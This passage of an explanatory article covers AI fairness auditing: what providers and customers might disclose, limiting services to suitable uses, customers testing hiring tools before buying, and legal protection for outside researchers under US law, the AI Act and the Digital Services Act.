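Customers would also describe personalisation, meaning what the system remembers about each user and how this affects its answers. Otherwise, an auditor who opens a new account may test a different system from the one a regular user sees. Raman and colleagues want customers to publish the general method and show each user the details of their own case. They also see value in publishing the standing instructions that a chatbot receives. DeepSeek has published instructions for its model to be "socially unbiased and positive in nature", though this doesn't show that the model follows them.

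The most sensitive disclosure is which social groups the users belong to. It would let auditors compare errors across the people a system serves. But a leak could endanger noncitizens and gay people, for example, and a repressive government could demand the data. Raman and colleagues propose giving demographic data only to auditors and public agencies, and keeping its collection, storage and analysis separate. Meta's surveys of its users show that a large company can collect such data, but it is unclear whether a small one could protect it. In the EU, the ban on giving other parties access to the data would probably limit auditors to totals.

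Raman and colleagues want to avoid overburdening small firms by making duties depend on how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how many people it reaches and which groups bear the harm. They reject a test based only on computing power, because even a simple model can discriminate in lending. A small lender would still have duties, but lighter ones than a large model provider.

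Affected people could supply some of the missing context by reporting harmful outputs. The AI Incident Database already collects reports of AI failures. But people tend to report obvious failures, and if a system ranks a woman's application slightly too low, she will probably never know. Raman and colleagues therefore want incident reports to supplement audits.

### Limiting services to suitable uses

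A provider could reduce the number of contexts in which its service is used, instead of telling auditors about every possible one. Lewicki and colleagues suggest that providers consider limiting a service to the regions or industries it suits, and use contracts to rule out others. Their example is a service that checks customers' identities when they sign up for financial products. Someone might reuse it to estimate ages for an adult website, or for police surveillance. They argue that the provider should consider not building the service if the list of warnings and assumptions grows too long.

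With a clear limit, an auditor would know which population and task to test, but not the customer's threshold or whether customers obey the limit. To check whether they obey it, the provider would have to monitor what they send, which may include applicants' or patients' private data. Limits also give providers, many of them very large companies, more power to decide who may use AI and for what. Lewicki and colleagues themselves question whether providers should have this role.

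In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire face analysis features that inferred emotion, gender and age, and would require customers to apply for access to facial recognition. These changes probably prevented some bad uses. But approval requirements can also shut out independent testers, so providers that restrict a service should make an exception for them.

Both laws give providers an incentive to restrict uses in their terms, whether or not they enforce the restrictions. In Colorado, a provider owes documents only for a use that it marketed, configured or contracted for. In the EU, a ban on high-risk use can end a provider's duty to help a customer that becomes a provider itself. A provider that forbids using its model for hiring but never checks whether customers comply could avoid these duties while employers keep using the model to hire. Regulators would need to look at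 how customers use a service as well as what its terms allow.

### Testing before buying

Customers know their own setting best, so Lewicki and colleagues suggest that they test a service before choosing it. An employer could run a hiring tool on its past applications with its own threshold, which would supply the missing deployment setting and much of the missing information about the population. The employer would not have to publish its records or reveal its business plans to the provider, though it would usually have to send the provider the old applications.

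Small firms have few records and little expertise, which makes auditing difficult. If an employer has 100 past applicants from each of two groups, and about half of each group is selected, the gap in selection rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the employer would notice only a large fault. It could learn more by changing only the names on the same applications, but this would miss other causes of unfairness, such as a penalty for career breaks.

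Access is also uneven because fully managed services are hard to try before buying. A large employer could refuse to sign a contract until it gets a proper trial, but small employers probably couldn't unless several joined together.

Lewicki and colleagues showed in their experiments that customers could use public data to test an AI service for bias before buying it. But they found little research on how customers use these services, so nobody knows how many run such tests.

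### Protecting outside researchers

A provider's terms may forbid automated queries or fictitious accounts, both of which auditors often need. Raman and colleagues support a safe harbour, which would legally protect auditors who test systems in good faith. They also repeat earlier calls for broader access, common auditing standards and mandatory publication of audit results.

A safe harbour would protect the evidence auditors can already collect, especially when a provider dislikes the findings, but it would not by itself restore the missing context. It would cost companies little money, but people who want to steal a model or evade a filter might pose as researchers. A law could reduce this risk by, for example, limiting the number of queries and protecting only researchers who avoid other people's private data.

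Several US researchers planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which would break the sites' terms. In 2020, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a site's terms would not by itself be a crime under the main US computer-hacking law. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

The AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption helps researchers who build their own models, but gives them no right to test anyone else's.

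Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to what auditors need. It lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from very large online platforms to study risks such as discrimination. A researcher could use it to ask a large social network for data on how often it removes posts about different groups. Researchers can't use the law to request data from a small newspaper's comment section, or from a hiring service whose only users are employers and their applicants.
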